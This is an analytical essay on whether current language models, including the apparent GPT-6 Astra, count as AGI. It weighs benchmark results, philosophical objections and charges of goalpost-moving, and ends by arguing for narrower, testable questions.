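On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing for GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a claim that Astra qualifies as AGI, but Brockman's words were more guarded. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

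According to Bu Shuqing's report for Wallstreetcn, Brockman said in an interview recorded before the launch that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI, but he didn't say which.

Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. In any case, Brockman's remark adds little evidence, because he didn't claim that Astra met the definition in OpenAI's charter or name another test that would have settled the matter.

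### Do models pass everything that typical people pass?

On the best evidence available, the test results don't show that general intelligence has been reached. People did far better than GPT-6 Astra on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test of judging scenes from pictures. This counterexample makes the third premise false as stated.

A defender could restrict the premise to abilities that general intelligence requires, and point out that Helen Keller would have failed this test too. That is a good reply for one ability, but it can't excuse every failure. For almost anything a chess program can't do, some person can't do it either, so excusing each failure separately would make the program look generally intelligent. It is better to compare a model's whole set of abilities with those of one person at a time. A model that is poor only at judging pictures resembles a blind person who can do everything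 else. Each further gap that turns out to be real makes that comparison harder.

The ARC Prize Foundation thinks that such gaps remain. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus list several in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature. They say models lack lasting goals, do badly at long tasks, and depend on people to set tasks and correct results. The claim about long tasks no longer holds up well, at least for software, as METR's time horizons show.

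They also cite economic evidence, including Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about what the models can do, because it is a forecast and a small effect could have other causes, such as firms being slow to reorganize their work.

### Does it matter how a model gets its answers?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in Daily Nous that we should judge people and machines differently even when they give the same answers. A quick look is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store is real, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent years making imitation apples. Likewise, we know that engineers built language models, which didn't grow up or go to school as people do.

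This reasoning is sound, and it is a good argument for harder tests. But when another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, could persuade him that a machine was intelligent, he said no, because a large enough look-up table could perform just as well. He thinks an intelligent system must produce its answers in a way "appropriately similar" to ours. He also admits that we don't understand how we produce our own answers, so nobody can yet check whether a model meets this condition.

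Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. We know how language models work, because people built them to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this mechanism fully explains what they do, so we needn't suppose that they are intelligent. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism couldn't explain.

It is hard to see how any machine could meet that standard, since its mechanism produces everything it does. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would seem to imply that people aren't intelligent either. Knowing what a model was trained to do also doesn't tell us how it does it. Evolution favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but that hardly explains how someone solves a crossword. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were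 successful" in building such capable systems.

In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013), the philosopher Edward Feser defends a deeper objection, that thoughts have a definite meaning that no purely physical process can have. Suppose a calculator has only ever added numbers below a million. Its record fits addition, but it fits equally well a rule that gives the sum for numbers below a million and 5 otherwise. Nothing physical about the calculator determines which rule it follows, whereas a person doing a sum definitely means addition. If this argument is right, no test result could show that a computer thinks.

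A person's record of sums fits the strange rule just as well, so the argument can't rest on behaviour. Feser answers that we can't coherently deny that we sometimes definitely add, because all our reasoning depends on it. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out the brain as what makes it true. Even if Feser is right, his conclusion is about the nature of thought, and a computer that didn't think in his sense could still do every task a person can.

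Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers designed language models to produce the signs of intelligence, so judging the models by those same signs is circular. This is a serious problem for the Turing test, because language models are trained to imitate human writing. It matters less for a game whose rules the model has to discover, because developers can't train a model on the rules of a game that nobody has written yet.

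Quattrociocchi and colleagues give an example in which people and models reach the same answers in different ways. When both judged the reliability of news sources, the models often gave the same ratings as people. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway.

This is a real weakness in the models that took part, and it shows that matching ratings can hide a difference. However, the difference showed up in what the models did, so a better test could score it. Examiners could ask for a rating and a level of confidence, then check whether people and models are right as often as they expect to be. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, without any wider capacity for abstract thought. Giving the pigeons a different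 task would likewise show what they can't do.

### Have critics moved the goalposts?

Supporters of the view that AGI is here often accuse critics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes a version of this complaint to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In his version, once machines master a skill that seemed uniquely human, people start to regard it as merely mechanical. Quattrociocchi and colleagues instead accuse supporters of lowering the standard so that current models can meet it.

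The way to check either charge is to look at what people said before the results came in:

| Test | Earlier statement | Result | Did the standard move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone would have to be generally intelligent | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 | Yes, with good reason |
| Turing test | Turing treated success as sufficient for thinking in 1950. Block argued in 1981 that it wasn't | GPT-4.5 won 73% of five-minute games in 2025 | Only for people who had agreed with Turing |
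| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Its makers said in January 2025 that a high score alone wouldn't suggest AGI | 74.2% in November 2026 | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize said at the launch in March 2026 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI | 99.9% with one harness in September 2026 | No |
| Nilsson's employment test | Nilsson said in 2005 that human-level AI could do most paid tasks | Not passed | No |

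Dropping a test because a machine has passed it can be reasonable. Hofstadter predicted that a program would need general intelligence to beat the best chess players, but Deep Blue did so and could do nothing else. Sanghi and Dowe's short program showed that average scores on IQ tests don't require general intelligence either. In both cases, anyone could name many things that nearly all people can do and the machine couldn't. A critic who drops a test but can't name any such thing is moving the goalposts.

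*Humanity's Last Exam* has said from the start that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, and it distinguished this from broader claims (quoted in University of Sydney, 2026). ARC Prize was also clear in advance about what its test would show, but readers are likely to think that passing a test with "AGI" in its name means AGI.

Definitions of AGI haven't moved steadily in one direction either. Some people set a high standard from the start. Gubrud wrote in 1997 of systems that could do nearly any work requiring human intelligence, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a 2014 description of machines that could "substitute for humans across the board". People who apply such a standard in 2026 may therefore have held it all along.

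Researchers around 2010 had not agreed on a testable definition of artificial general intelligence, so language models cannot have since met such a definition. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted in 2007 that the term wasn't fully well defined, and Legg and Hutter's formula had no pass mark. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say they see no evidence that models have met the original standards, but the lack of a specified standard weakens their argument too, because no one can tell whether a model has met it.

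### Can a critic rule out an update in advance?

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* presents some failures as strong evidence that current methods won't lead to AGI without a new breakthrough. To avoid being accused later of moving the goalposts, the author takes the unusual step of stating in advance that later models' success on the same examples will provide "zero evidence" of their ability to reach AGI.

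This position can be reasonable because the author expects developers to read the post and fix those particular failures. Without that expectation, it would seem inconsistent, because if failing a question counts against a theory, passing it should count at least a little in its favour.

Suppose that we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that current methods are enough for AGI. If they are, a model has a 20% chance of failing a certain kind of question, and if they aren't, it has an 80% chance:

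| What we observe | Chance that current methods are enough |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| A model fails the question | 20% |
| A later model passes the same question, after its developers have probably fixed the problem | Still 20% |
| A later model passes a new question of the same kind, which nobody has published | 50% |

The third row assumes that developers are equally likely to fix a published failure whether or not their methods are enough for AGI, so the fix is not evidence either way. The last row assumes that the new question is as informative as the first. A critic can therefore reasonably ignore success on the published examples, but not on new ones.

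### Is the question a good one?

The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles*, thinks the main problem with the Nature article is the question in its title. Human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Magnus also objects that the article moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence and film robots.

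Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. They acknowledge that some thinkers deny that even humans have it, but set this view aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. In Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have made the same assumption. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computing machine, which can carry out any computation that another such machine can, but it isn't clear that he thought intelligence could be universal in a similar way.

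Psychologists' technical concept of general intelligence doesn't settle whether language models have reached it. The general factor behind IQ scores can help to rank people, but it doesn't set a minimum below which someone has no general intelligence at all. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) nonetheless finds it surprising that AI researchers have largely debated general intelligence without using the psychological concept.

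Another commenter on Leiter Reports compares intelligence to the concept of a game, which Wittgenstein thought no single definition could capture. We usually get by without a definition, but if aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock, people might argue forever about whether that was a game. The commenter thinks language models are a similar case and that we need new categories for them.

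A vague concept can still have clear cases, though. Football is a game whether or not we count rock-staring as one, and a system that could do everything a typical person can would clearly have general intelligence on most ordinary uses of the term. Current models are harder to classify because they do many things far better than most people and at least one thing much worse.

The best way to make the question answerable is to narrow it. Researchers can test whether most adults still outperform the best models at judging scenes, or at learning a job over three months. People who disagree completely about what intelligence is could still agree on the results.
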